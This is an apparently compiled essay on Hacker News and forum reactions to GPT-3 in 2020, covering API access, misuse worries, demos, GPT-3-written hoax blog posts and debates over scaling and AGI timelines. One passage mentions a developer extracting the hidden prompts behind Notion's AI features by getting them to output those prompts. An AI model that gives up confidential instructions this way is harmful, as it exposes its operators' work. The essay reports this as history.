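# How Hacker News reacted to GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis in mid-2020

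## GPT-3 and the Hacker News threads about it

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, described it in a paper on 28 May 2020 and on 11 June began letting selected outsiders use it over the internet in a private test. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, but had nearly the same design. Its abilities were therefore direct evidence about the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple neural networks gain broad new abilities mainly from greater size, more data and more computation. That summer, users of Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site popular with programmers, argued over who would control the model, whether larger ones would keep improving, whether GPT-3 understood anything it wrote, and how much closer it brought human-level machine intelligence.

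### Predicting the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about four characters. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it has a sentence or an article. During training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows more probable. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so almost anything on the public web can serve as training material.

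Before GPT-3, the usual way to get useful work out of such a model was fine-tuning: further training on examples of one task, which changes the parameters and leaves a separate model for each job. As Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, this takes thousands or tens of thousands of examples per task, whereas a person can often manage with a few examples or a plain instruction. They tested whether a large enough model could do the same. In few-shot learning the examples go into the prompt, the text that the model has to continue, and the parameters stay as they are. Chuan Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (2020), an overview for the cloud-computing company Lambda, explained the idea with a translation prompt along these lines:

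```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
cheese =>
```

The most probable continuation is "fromage". A user only has to type a different prompt to switch the model to another task. Brown and colleagues ran most of their tests three ways: with an instruction and no examples (zero-shot), with one example, and with as many as would fit, typically between 10 and 100. The model's window of 2,048 tokens limited the number of examples because it had to hold both the prompt and the answer.

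It was unclear whether the examples teach the model a new task on the spot or only help it find a pattern it had already absorbed in training. Li thought the second was more likely and compared the examples to a filter that picks out the relevant material more narrowly as the prompt includes more examples.

### Size, data and cost

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to isolate the effect of size. "GPT-3" usually means the largest. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI kept GPT-2's architecture, except for a change in how some layers draw on earlier parts of the text, and scaled it up. The smallest GPT-3 model has 12 layers and the largest has 96.

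GPT-3's training set held 499 billion tokens. In Li's breakdown, 410 billion came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that OpenAI filtered for quality. Another 67 billion came from two collections of books, 19 billion from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 3 billion from Wikipedia. OpenAI trained the model on only 300 billion tokens and favoured the sources it trusted more, so training covered Wikipedia about three times but less than half of the Common Crawl text. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a workshop on GPT-3, gives the size of the training text as 570 gigabytes, compared with 40 for GPT-2, though in the GPT-3 paper the 570 gigabytes covers only the filtered Common Crawl.

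A training set this broad makes testing harder because the web also contains benchmark questions and their answers. OpenAI had meant to remove the overlaps, but a bug left some in, and by then retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead built a "clean" version of each benchmark, without any question that shared a run of roughly 13 words with the training text, and compared the scores. Most scores barely changed, but they marked a few results as suspect, including a high score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense.

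OpenAI did not publish what it cost to train GPT-3. The $4.6 million figure that circulated is Li's outside estimate, and it is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Training took 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Li assumed that a V100, the Nvidia chip OpenAI used, could in theory perform 28 trillion a second, so one chip would have needed 355 years. At Lambda's rental price of $1.50 an hour, that comes to about $4.6 million. The estimate covers a single run of the largest model, leaving out salaries, failed attempts and the seven smaller models. OpenAI also trained on a cluster that Microsoft provided, on terms Li did not know. The assumed speed is rough too, because the V100 has special circuits that are four times as fast in theory, while real training jobs seldom reach a chip's theoretical speed.

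The finished model was also too large for a hobbyist to run. Its parameters take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the largest graphics card Li knew of had 48 gigabytes of memory.

### What it could and could not do

GPT-3's best-known benchmark result came on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a whole passage to predict its last word. The previous record was 68.0%. Brown and colleagues got 76.2% from GPT-3 with no examples, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several. They guessed that the model needs several examples to recognise the fill-in-the-blank format. That explanation fits Li's filter at least as well as it fits the idea of a model learning a task afresh.

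GPT-3's results were more mixed on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding. With 32 examples per task, it averaged 71.8, compared with 69.0 for BERT-Large, a well-known 2018 Google model that researchers had fine-tuned for each task, and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. Its scores varied widely between tests. On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, it scored 92.0, within three points of the record. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4, no better than chance. It also did poorly at reading comprehension, correctly answering 46.8% of English exam questions for Chinese high-school pupils, against 90.0% for the best fine-tuned model.

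Li reported that GPT-3 beat the best fine-tuned systems at translating French and German into English. The paper's numbers support this, but Brown and colleagues doubted that the older scores they had found were the true state of the art.

In the May 2020 paper, GPT-3 scored below specialised systems on most benchmarks, sometimes far below, and few laboratories could afford such a model. Yet nobody had trained it for any of these tasks, and on most of them the scores rose with size across the eight models tested. Much of the later argument on Hacker News was about whether the low scores and high price mattered more than the model's generality and the gains from size.

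The result that travelled furthest outside the field was a test of whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones. Brown and colleagues gave the models the headlines and subheadings of real news stories and had them write articles of about 200 words. They then asked around 80 people in the United States to judge whether each article came from a human or a machine. Participants were right 86% of the time about a deliberately bad model, 76% of the time about the smallest GPT-3 and 52% of the time about the largest. The margin of error on that last figure ran from 49% to 54%, which is consistent with guessing. Accuracy varied by article. Only 12% of judgements were right on a story about a split in the United Methodist Church, compared with 61% on one about a celebrity's dinner jacket, which wrongly named Megyn Kelly as the host of "The Tonight Show". The test measured whether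 short news prose sounded human, not whether it was true, and participants had little time or reason to check the facts.

### The threads

Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, runs Hacker News. Users submit links, comment on them and can vote them up but not down. The basic ranking formula divides a submission's points by a power of its age, so a link needs votes quickly to reach the front page and usually drops off it within a day. User flags, moderators' decisions and software that demotes overheated arguments also affect the order. Programmers and start-up founders make up much of the readership. Accounts don't require real names, so nobody can tell how many of the voters on a given thread knew the research. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, thought at the time that the site's core audience was unusually enthusiastic. He wrote on Twitter that "Hackers are fascinated by GPT-3",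 while to everyone else it seemed a toy.

Lambda's *GPT-3 A Hitchhiker's Guide*, a collection of links about the model, recorded the vote and comment counts for the main threads as of September 2020. The table also includes the thread on OpenAI's announcement of the API, which outside programmers used to access the model. The counts for that thread come from a later copy.

| Thread | Date (2020) | Points | Comments |
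|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 11 June | 516 | 164 |
| GPT-3: Language Models are Few-Shot Learners (the paper) | 29 May | 431 | 291 |
| GPT-3 (Gwern Branwen's essay) | 18 July | 291 | 200 |
| Tempering Expectations for GPT-3 and OpenAI's API | 18 July | 256 | 181 |
| GPT-3 Creative Fiction | not given | 234 | 97 |
| Why GPT-3 Matters | not given | 198 | 142 |
| How GPT-3 Works | 27 July | 175 | 58 |
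| GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper? | not given | 142 | 80 |

The eight threads have about 1,200 comments in total. This section uses only the counts from the thread on the paper itself, which aren't enough to determine its general tone.

The counts are relevant to a later story about the paper's reception. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist and early advocate of the scaling hypothesis, wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that the paper appeared "to no fanfare and much scoffing", and that the title "A Disappointing Paper" summed up the consensus. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Branwen had made the narrower complaint that there was "remarkably little interest from researchers".

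"No fanfare" describes OpenAI's launch of GPT-3 but not the paper's early reception on Hacker News. OpenAI's web page for the paper, *Language models are few-shot learners* (2020), opens with the technical abstract, whereas its announcement of the API (2020) opens with a product and an invitation to request access. On Hacker News, the paper's page got 431 points, according to Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, which lists the scores of OpenAI's own web pages. Of those pages, only the API announcement and Jukebox, a music generator that got 470, scored higher in 2020. Image GPT, which applied the same method to pictures, got 276. By early June, Li was already writing that GPT-3 had "generated a lot of discussion on Hacker News".

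The scoffing is harder to check, because a vote for a submission doesn't necessarily mean agreement with its claims. People vote for a link because they admire the work, want others to argue about it, or want to find it again, and a reader who thought GPT-3 a colossal waste of money could not downvote the submission. The number of comments helps only a little. The paper drew about two comments for every three points and the API announcement about one for every three, but an admiring discussion and a hostile one can produce the same ratio. The thread on "A Disappointing Paper?", a post which argued that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2, finished with a third of the paper's points. That is weak evidence against a disappointed consensus, since commentary often draws fewer votes than the news it comments on.

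Gwern's narrower claim was about researchers, and most of the surviving evidence of what they thought is from later in the year. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, called *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* "a seminal paper", and in December the conference gave Brown and colleagues one of its awards for outstanding papers. Participants in the workshop behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come just from more parameters and data. This doesn't contradict Gwern, who also remembered opinion turning within half a year, after people had spent months looking at the API's output.

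## The API and the demos: access, misuse and selected examples

Most outsiders could see what GPT-3 would write only through the OpenAI API, which opened on 11 June 2020. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, and a customer's program sent a prompt there over the internet and got back GPT-3's continuation. OpenAI called this a "text in, text out" interface and offered it for almost any task in English, at a time when most AI products did one job.

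OpenAI gave access to the API by invitation. TNW's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described a free, two-month private test and named Reddit as an early customer that was exploring whether the system could help moderate its forums. Everyone else joined a waiting list. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a round-up from that summer, reported that only a few companies and researchers had access at first and that OpenAI began inviting people from the list some weeks later. By 18 September, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme alone.

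OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The largest models were so expensive to run that mainly large companies could have used a download, whereas small firms could afford to send prompts. And if customers misused the model, OpenAI could cut off their access, which it could not do once people had copies.

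### Whether a rented model is open

OpenAI had ties to Hacker News. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, posted the link to the announcement, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, had earlier led Y Combinator, which owns the site. A moderator replied to the charge that the site favoured OpenAI. The announcement scored only slightly higher than OpenAI's music generator had that year, but this doesn't show whether the charge was true, because favouritism would have raised both scores.

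In the thread "OpenAI API" (11 June 2020), the user wildermuthn said the API democratized a model that few could train. This was partly fair, since hardly anyone reading Hacker News could have paid to train such a model or run it at home. YeGoblynQueenne replied that users could neither inspect the model nor change it, and sillysaurusx said that a model outsiders cannot run is not open. Wildermuthn was asking how many people could use GPT-3, while the critics were asking how many could study it or build on it without OpenAI's permission.

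YeGoblynQueenne was right about inspection, since the API returned text but did not expose the model's parameters. The point about changing the model needs qualifying, because OpenAI's announcement said that customers could train the model further on their own examples. But in mid-July Brockman was still hinting that this feature would arrive later in the month, so most early users could only work with the prompt. OpenAI could change the model at any time, and it told customers that it was constantly upgrading its technology. The API's replies included a dated model name, so researchers could see which version had produced them, but they could not keep a copy of it.

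OpenAI's history strengthened the complaint. Its founders had set it up in 2015 as a non-profit, to pursue research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". According to Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, a review of the model's commercial uses, OpenAI restructured in March 2019 into a company with capped profits. Microsoft committed that July to invest $1 billion over a decade, and in September 2020 it obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Dale thought the licence would probably leave the API alone, but it still weakened the argument from the model's size. Even if only large organisations could run GPT-3, so that publishing it would not have helped a hobbyist, its size was no reason to keep it from universities with their own computing clusters or from Microsoft's competitors.

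### Whether it could pay

The user m_ke objected to the business itself, arguing that GPT-3 was too costly to run and would soon be outdated. Outsiders had little evidence to judge this in June, because OpenAI had published neither a price nor its running costs. Prices leaked later, and Dale reported them as $100 a month for 2 million tokens and $400 for 10 million, or four to five cents per thousand tokens, with 100,000 tokens free. The $100 plan would have covered well over a million words a month. Some people found this expensive, and Dale thought it would shut out all but the keenest lone researchers. But about a thousand customers on the $400 plan would have paid back Li's $4.6 million estimate for the training run within a year, not counting the cost of running the model, which OpenAI did not publish.

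The forecast that GPT-3 would soon be outdated was correct. By January 2023 anyone could download BLOOM-176B, a model of about the same size. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, ran it from a Google notebook by downloading 8 of its 352 gigabytes and using a network of other people's graphics chips for the rest. He also recorded OpenAI's 2023 announcement of a newer model, gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, and price cuts. But m_ke's conclusion about the business did not follow. A company that rents out a model can replace it without asking customers to install anything, so the API outlasted the model it opened with. The falling prices also suggest that the cost of running such models was not the fixed obstacle it seemed in 2020, though price cuts alone don't show that OpenAI was making money.

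Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, raised a different commercial problem in his July post "Tempering Expectations for GPT-3 and OpenAI's API". Every start-up building on the API had the same model, so often only the prompt set one product apart, and a competitor could work out the prompt. In late 2022, a developer known as swyx worked out the prompts behind the new AI features in Notion, a note-taking program, by getting the features to output them.

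### Selling what had been too dangerous to publish

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but initially withheld the full model, citing concerns about malicious use. It released a version with 124 million parameters immediately, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Many critics thought the caution was a publicity stunt. Dale did not claim to know whether publicity was a motive, but judged from Altman's later interviews that the company was serious.

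Sixteen months after that first announcement, OpenAI was offering businesses its far larger successor. TNW opened its report with this contrast. Critics in the Hacker News thread made the same comparison and expected people to use the model for spam and fake news. Defenders answered that a company selling an API can monitor it for abuse and stop it.

The defenders had the better explanation of why OpenAI treated the two models differently. With GPT-2, OpenAI had warned that nobody can recall a published model, and the API avoided that danger. That didn't necessarily make the API safe, because OpenAI could stop abuse only if it noticed it. It could see the text passing through its servers, but not where a customer later posted it or under whose name. A request for a cheerful product review looks much the same whether it comes from a shop drafting sample copy or from someone faking customer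 reviews.

In June, OpenAI said it would end API access for harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), but admitted it could not foresee every use. By 18 September it had published stricter rules. OpenAI now reviewed every application before it went live, asking how open-ended the application was, who would use it and how its makers would deal with misuse. The company preferred applications that limited the length and topic of the output or had a person check it. Dale welcomed these rules but wondered how well they would work as applications multiplied, and expected dilemmas like those Facebook and Twitter faced in moderating posts.

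Shutting out bad customers also would not prevent harm from innocent prompts, because GPT-3 could produce racist and sexist text that nobody had asked for. Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, got antisemitic tweets from an app built on it. In July, OpenAI's web page for trying out the model had a detector for toxic text, but programs that called the API directly did not yet have one.

### The July demos

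Invitations went out more widely in July, and recipients posted their results on Twitter. The demo that spread furthest came from Sharif Shameem, a web developer. He typed a description such as "a button that looks like a watermelon", GPT-3 returned the code for it, and his program displayed the result as part of a web page. He soon got GPT-3 to produce small working applications. Other people built a command line that took plain English instead of shell commands, and a spreadsheet function that called GPT-3. Artists and writers used it to generate prose. Mario Klingemann gave it a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and got back a story about Londoners and Twitter in a fair imitation of Jerome's style.

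John Carmack, who pioneered 3D graphics in games such as *Doom*, wrote that GPT-3's ability to "sort of write code" gave him a slight shiver. Altman tried to temper the excitement, writing that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much." MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* said that the model's successes read more like cut-and-paste jobs than original work.

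Developers generally made the demos just by writing a prompt, often with a few examples in it, which makes the range of the demos more impressive. Many viewers assumed that the developers had retrained GPT-3 for each one. The posts often left out the prompt and seldom mentioned how many attempts had failed, so viewers couldn't tell from a video of one good web page whether the program worked nine times in ten or one time in ten.

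Woolf was one of the few who gave a success rate. He fed GPT-3 his own tweets and judged 30–40% of the new ones it wrote funny enough to use, compared with 5–10% for GPT-2. Lambda repeated the implied failure rate of 60–70%, which Woolf considered hopeless for a commercial product. If GPT-3 needs three tries on average to produce a web component, and each try takes several seconds, a programmer may be better off writing it by hand.

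Gwern Branwen gave a similar estimate for fiction, reported by Dale: finding one sample worth showing took about 100 tries with GPT-2 and about five with GPT-3. Woolf's figures imply a three- to eightfold improvement and Gwern's a twentyfold one. Neither is a controlled measurement, since each writer judged the output by personal taste and Gwern's result depended on carefully refined prompts. Still, both found that GPT-3 failed more often than it succeeded and that GPT-2 had been far worse, so the people complaining about selected examples and the people excited by the progress were both describing the model correctly.

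Failures matter less when the user can easily spot them. Anyone can throw away an unfunny tweet. Most of the early businesses that Dale found drafted emails, job advertisements or slogans for a customer to accept, edit or reject. One of the email companies had already raised $2.6 million. Selection helps much less with factual questions, because a person who doesn't know the answer can't tell which outputs to discard. Dale put two apps in this riskier group, one that answered fitness questions and one that turned legal language into plain English.

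Newspapers also published selected output. The *Guardian* ran an essay with a headline stating that a robot had written all of it, then explained in a note that GPT-3 had produced eight essays and editors had picked the best parts of each. This is stronger selection than picking the best of eight essays, since a spliced essay can be more coherent than any of its sources.

### Posts that passed as human

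Two articles that July used GPT-3 demos to trick their readers. Manuel Araoz, an Argentine programmer and co-founder of the blockchain company OpenZeppelin, published a post on his own site, dated 18 July and titled "OpenAI's GPT-3 may be the biggest thing since bitcoin". It described how he had secretly posted GPT-3's text on a Bitcoin forum and won admirers there. At the end, Araoz revealed that this had never happened and that GPT-3 had written the article. His prompt was his biography, the title, some tags and a two-sentence summary. He generated fewer than ten versions, kept one whose style resembled his own and changed only spacing and formatting.

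The article reads smoothly but has mistakes that a careful reader could have caught. It refers to a table of results that isn't there. It dates the forum experiment to May, before the API had opened, and lists among GPT-3's predecessors a model called PTB, which OpenAI never made. Because Araoz confessed on the same page, we can't learn from the post how many readers would have kept believing it.

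Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, waited longer to reveal that GPT-3 had written his posts. According to TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020), he started a blog under the name Adolos and wrote a headline and introduction for each post. He then had GPT-3 continue the text and published the best of several outputs with very little editing. He chose self-help because he thought GPT-3 was better at emotional language than at logic. "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking" reached first place on Hacker News in mid-July, with 198 points and 71 comments. The blog had 26,000 views in a week, and news outlets reported that it had fooled thousands of people.

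The views don't support that, because a view only means that someone clicked on a headline, and Porr had written the headlines. Votes are hardly better evidence. TechTalks sorted the comments into 22 conversations and found only one that endorsed the article. In most of the others, people shared their own experiences of procrastination, and one person who offered advice admitted to not having read the article yet. A dull article can do well on Hacker News, whoever wrote it, if programmers like to talk about its subject.

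Some readers did take the post for human work, however. One commenter, speculating about the author, suggested that people who write such posts are generally productive and have only small lapses. Another quoted the post's definition of creative thinking and argued with it. These readers are better evidence for Porr's case than his traffic figures, though there are only a handful.

Porr also claimed that only one person had noticed. But several commenters in the thread named GPT-3 as the writer, though some may have been joking. One called the article "either something written by GPT-3, or the human equivalent" and said it had no substance. Another user scolded this commenter for an unfair insult, and TechTalks reported that users downvoted a comment voicing such a suspicion. Hacker News expects civility, which gives readers some reason to keep their suspicions to themselves, so more people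 probably had doubts than said so publicly.

TechTalks suspected Porr of more editing than he admitted, because another post contained a remark about obstacles overcome "since I've started this blog", and GPT-3 could not have known where its text would appear. This is weak evidence, since bloggers often write sentences like that and GPT-3 had trained on many blogs. A better reason for caution is that Porr did not publish his settings, his full prompts or the outputs he rejected, so nobody could repeat the experiment. The other posts were visibly worse than the one that succeeded, and few people shared them. OpenAI's own test with news articles is much stronger evidence that GPT-3's short prose could pass as human, because participants knew that a machine might be the author and still did little better than chance.

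Porr's blog is more relevant to the dispute over misuse. OpenAI had not given him access, so he asked a PhD student who had it to run his prompts, and published the results under a false name. The blog was harmless, but a spammer could have done the same. The monitoring that defenders of the API relied on did not stop the hoax from reaching the top of Hacker News.

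## Whether larger models would keep improving, and how soon AGI might come

If language models kept gaining new abilities as they grew larger, a company might mainly need money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks.

Gwern Branwen wrote the best-known case for this view. It began as a section of a monthly newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020), and Gwern reported in *July 2020 News* (2020) having "considerably expanded" it. The Hacker News thread about it dates from 18 July, so readers there may have seen a shorter text than the essay now online as *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Gwern has kept editing the essay, which now includes a passage dated 26 October 2020, an appendix discussing a robot system from 2022, and an editor's note from October 2025. The central passage on prediction was there by the time the blogger nostalgebraist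 quoted it in a critical post, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021).

### Gwern's argument

Loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, had fallen smoothly as models grew. Gwern had expected the gains to fade by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 passed that size and its loss still followed the trend. Models with trillions of parameters therefore looked worth the $10 million to $100 million that Gwern estimated they would cost.

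Few-shot learning had also appeared without anyone training for it, and Brown and colleagues found that it improved greatly with model size. Gwern argued that neural networks learn easy tricks first. A small table of memorised sums takes up less room in a network than a general method of addition. But the web contains far too many sums to memorise, so with enough text and parameters, the most compact way to predict the answers is to do the arithmetic. Gwern thought few-shot learning arose similarly, as the most compact way to handle a huge variety of tasks. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted the model size at which it would appear.

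The next claim was that predicting text well enough requires modelling what the text is about. Gwern measured progress in bits per character, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5, learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4, and learning which words occur together reduces it to just under 3. Sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits, and people achieve about 0.7.

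The later improvements lower a model's loss by only a tiny fraction of a bit, but they matter a great deal to meaning. Gwern gave the example of "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things". Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but a model that always got such pronouns right would gain less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guessed. Keeping track of whether a character is alive or dead would gain it less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. If so, most of what people call intelligence lies in the last small gap between the model's loss and a human's.

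Gwern had not found this convincing as pure theory, because a model might need more text than exists, or might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it had gained new abilities at a size that a company could afford. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2, which its critics disputed.

Gwern also thought there was plenty of room for improvement. GPT-3's design dated from early 2018. It learned only from text, which it read in one direction, and its training data would fit on a laptop. Training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), only about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Gwern estimated that a model a hundred times larger would cost about a hundredth of what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

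### One curve, two readings

The smooth fall in loss had a formula. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which related loss L to the number of parameters N:

```
L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076
```

Nc is a constant fitted to the data, and the formula holds only if the model has enough training text. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. When we divide one model's loss by the other's, Nc cancels out:

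```
L(GPT-3) / L(GPT-2) = 117^(-0.076) ≈ 0.70
```

The formula predicts a fall in loss of about 30%. Very few things in machine learning were so predictable, and a laboratory could estimate the result of a multimillion-dollar training run before paying for it. But loss falls slowly as models grow. Doubling the parameters cuts it by only 5%, a tenfold increase cuts it by 16%, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

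Gwern's essay overstates the improvement. Gwern writes that GPT-3 "halved" GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats, a unit worth about 1.44 bits. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was about 25%. Gwern also asks what another 30% fall might bring, which by the same formula would take about a thousand times as much computation. The correction arguably makes that question more interesting, since a fall of only 25% was enough to produce everything people found striking in GPT-3.

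Nobody could answer Gwern's question from the formula, because loss does not measure any particular skill. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an analysis of GPT-3's benchmark results, pointed out that the scaling laws describe next-token prediction and do not directly give scores on other tasks.

Some readers on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed the risks of advanced AI, also noticed that two of the scaling laws from Kaplan and colleagues, one for computation and another for data, contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days. Beyond that point, the law for computation predicted a lower loss than the amount of text could support. GPT-3 had already used more than a third of that computation.

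### "A Disappointing Paper?"

Nostalgebraist, who ran a Tumblr bot built on GPT-2, wrote "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper?" in late May 2020, just after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Nostalgebraist dismissed GPT-3 as a bigger GPT-2, arguing that GPT-2 had already shown that enlarging this kind of network worked and that other companies had since acted on this. Nvidia had built a model with 8.3 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion.

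Nostalgebraist, an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, did not deny that loss would keep falling, but objected to what OpenAI had chosen to measure and how little the measurements showed. On the SuperGLUE language tests, one example in the prompt helped but adding more made little further difference, which did not look like a system learning as it went along. In the arithmetic tests, OpenAI had put 50 solved sums in the prompt, and nostalgebraist asked what a model could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the first forty-nine. For practical work, preparing examples and fine-tuning a small model for a few days would usually give better results with far less computation.

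The strongest reply in the comments was that confirming a prediction is useful even when the result is unsurprising. One commenter had already believed that larger models would do better but suspected a hidden catch, and GPT-3 removed much of that doubt. Nostalgebraist answered that OpenAI was advertising few-shot learning as a new ability, and that this claim needed better evidence than a continued fall in loss.

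They also disagreed about how to read the graphs. On many tasks, few-shot scores barely rose as the models grew, and nostalgebraist doubted that few-shot scores would catch up with fine-tuning. A critic replied that scores on other tasks had stayed flat and then improved suddenly at the largest sizes, so a flat line did not show that a task was out of reach. Later results on WiC, a word-meaning test on which GPT-3 had scored no better than chance, support the critic. Matt Brockman closed about half the gap to the fine-tuned models on WiC just by writing better prompts, so the original flat line was partly a result of OpenAI's prompts.

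In the 2021 post, nostalgebraist narrowed the dispute further by accepting most of the enthusiasts' case. The post agreed that loss would continue to fall as companies spent more, perhaps all the way to the limit set by the randomness of text, and that a model that reached this limit would have a large share of all human abilities. But nostalgebraist argued that none of this shows how much more intelligent an affordable increase in size would make a model. If the useful abilities lay at the very end of the curve, reaching them might take an impossible amount of computation.

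The post's best evidence was the fine-tuned BERT-Large, which was about 500 times smaller than GPT-3 but did about as well on most of the tasks OpenAI compared them on. Either the prompts failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could do, or making the model 500 times larger had added very little. A note that nostalgebraist added in November 2021 favours the first explanation, at least for smaller models. Researchers had found a way to tune prompts automatically, which made GPT-type models competitive with BERT models of similar size.

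Another objection was that a GPT-type model does the same amount of computation for every token, whether the next word is "the" or the answer to a long calculation, so it can't solve a problem in one pass through the network if the problem takes more steps than fit in that pass. A larger model has room for more steps, but there is still a limit. This is correct, and it helps explain why GPT-3 did badly at sums with many digits. But it is less of a barrier than it sounds, because a model can write out intermediate steps and read them back, which gives it another pass for every token it writes. By 2022 Gwern was reporting "really striking gains" from such methods.

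### Mice, humans and a trillion parameters

Commenters in a July thread about a Google translation model with 600 billion parameters discussed how large these models might get. One user noted that models had grown from under 1 billion parameters to 600 billion in a very short time, and expected someone to aim for 10 trillion soon after passing 1 trillion. The user conceded that benchmark scores showed diminishing returns, but thought the models' text was getting steadily harder to tell from human writing.

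Another user noted that a trillion parameters would be about the number of synapses in a mouse's brain and about 1% of the number in a human's, but added that the comparison was probably just for fun. Someone else defended the comparison, arguing that a synapse does roughly the same job as a parameter. Others replied that a model has no body to learn about the world with, and that evolution has built useful assumptions into animal brains that nobody yet knew how to copy.

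The thread also contained a good reason to distrust parameter counts. Google had built a model with 137 billion parameters in 2017, but it showed nothing like GPT-3's range of abilities. Both Google models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network, whereas GPT-3 uses all its parameters every time. A mouse has a trillion synapses and can't write an essay, so we can't judge how near a model is to human ability from the count alone.

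Some users worried more about who could take part. One expected big companies to dominate language research because only they could train a trillion-parameter model, and complained that even a modest network would not run on a home graphics card.

### The overhang, and people who changed their forecasts

In July a post on LessWrong argued that AI might be in an "overhang", meaning that companies could already afford to build far larger models but had not chosen to. GPT-3 had cost a few million dollars, which is very little for Google or Facebook. The author expected GPT-3 to trigger projects a hundred times larger within months.

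In the comments, people asked why Google, which had invented this type of network, had not already built such a model. Gwern answered that Google Brain and DeepMind, the company's two AI laboratories, did not share OpenAI's belief in scaling. Google Brain wanted results it could use in products, while DeepMind expected to need a series of separate inventions, each reproducing some part of what the brain does. Others saw practical obstacles. For example, connecting hundreds of thousands of chips is a much harder engineering problem than connecting hundreds.

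Several people wrote that summer that GPT-3 had changed their timelines, their forecasts of when AGI would arrive:

| Where | Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, on samples of GPT-3's writing | Even chance of human-level AGI | Within 40 years | Within 10 years |
| Reddit, on Gwern's GPT-3 samples | Arrival of human-level AI | Not given | About 30 years sooner |
| LessWrong, reply to nostalgebraist | "Transformative" AI within 5 years | 20% | 30% |
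| LessWrong, reply to nostalgebraist | Current techniques will lead to superintelligence | Under 30% | Over 60% |

The Reddit forecast came from a graduate student studying AI and language, in a thread that Gwern started. The student and the LessWrong commenter in the top row both changed their forecasts by about 30 years after reading hand-picked samples. Those samples are a poor basis for such a large change, although GPT-3's best output was evidence of what it could do.

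These four people also tell us little about opinion in general, because someone whose forecast has just moved by decades has more reason to post about it than someone whose forecast hasn't moved. One LessWrong user did describe a less dramatic reaction, panicking at first and then deciding that GPT-3 was roughly what anyone should have expected after GPT-2.

Nine months after the overhang post, when no company had announced anything close to a hundred times GPT-3's computation, the post's author recognised the same problem and called it "shrill". The author had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of GPT-3, knew of nobody else who had done so, and had wrongly treated this unusually strong reaction as typical.

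### What happened to the curve

Gwern was right that companies were slow to follow. As of 26 October 2020, *The Scaling Hypothesis* listed no comparable model that came near GPT-3, or even exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's model. But Gwern was wrong to think an arms race unlikely. By May 2022, Gwern's review *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reported that several organisations had their own versions of GPT-3, that DeepMind and Google Brain were both making scaling a priority, and that "the curves have not bent".

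Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had written about language models since 2015, was among those who had underestimated how much scaling would improve them. In November 2022 he wrote that he had "mispredicted" this, and that he and many others had turned too soon to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error (Karpathy, 2022).

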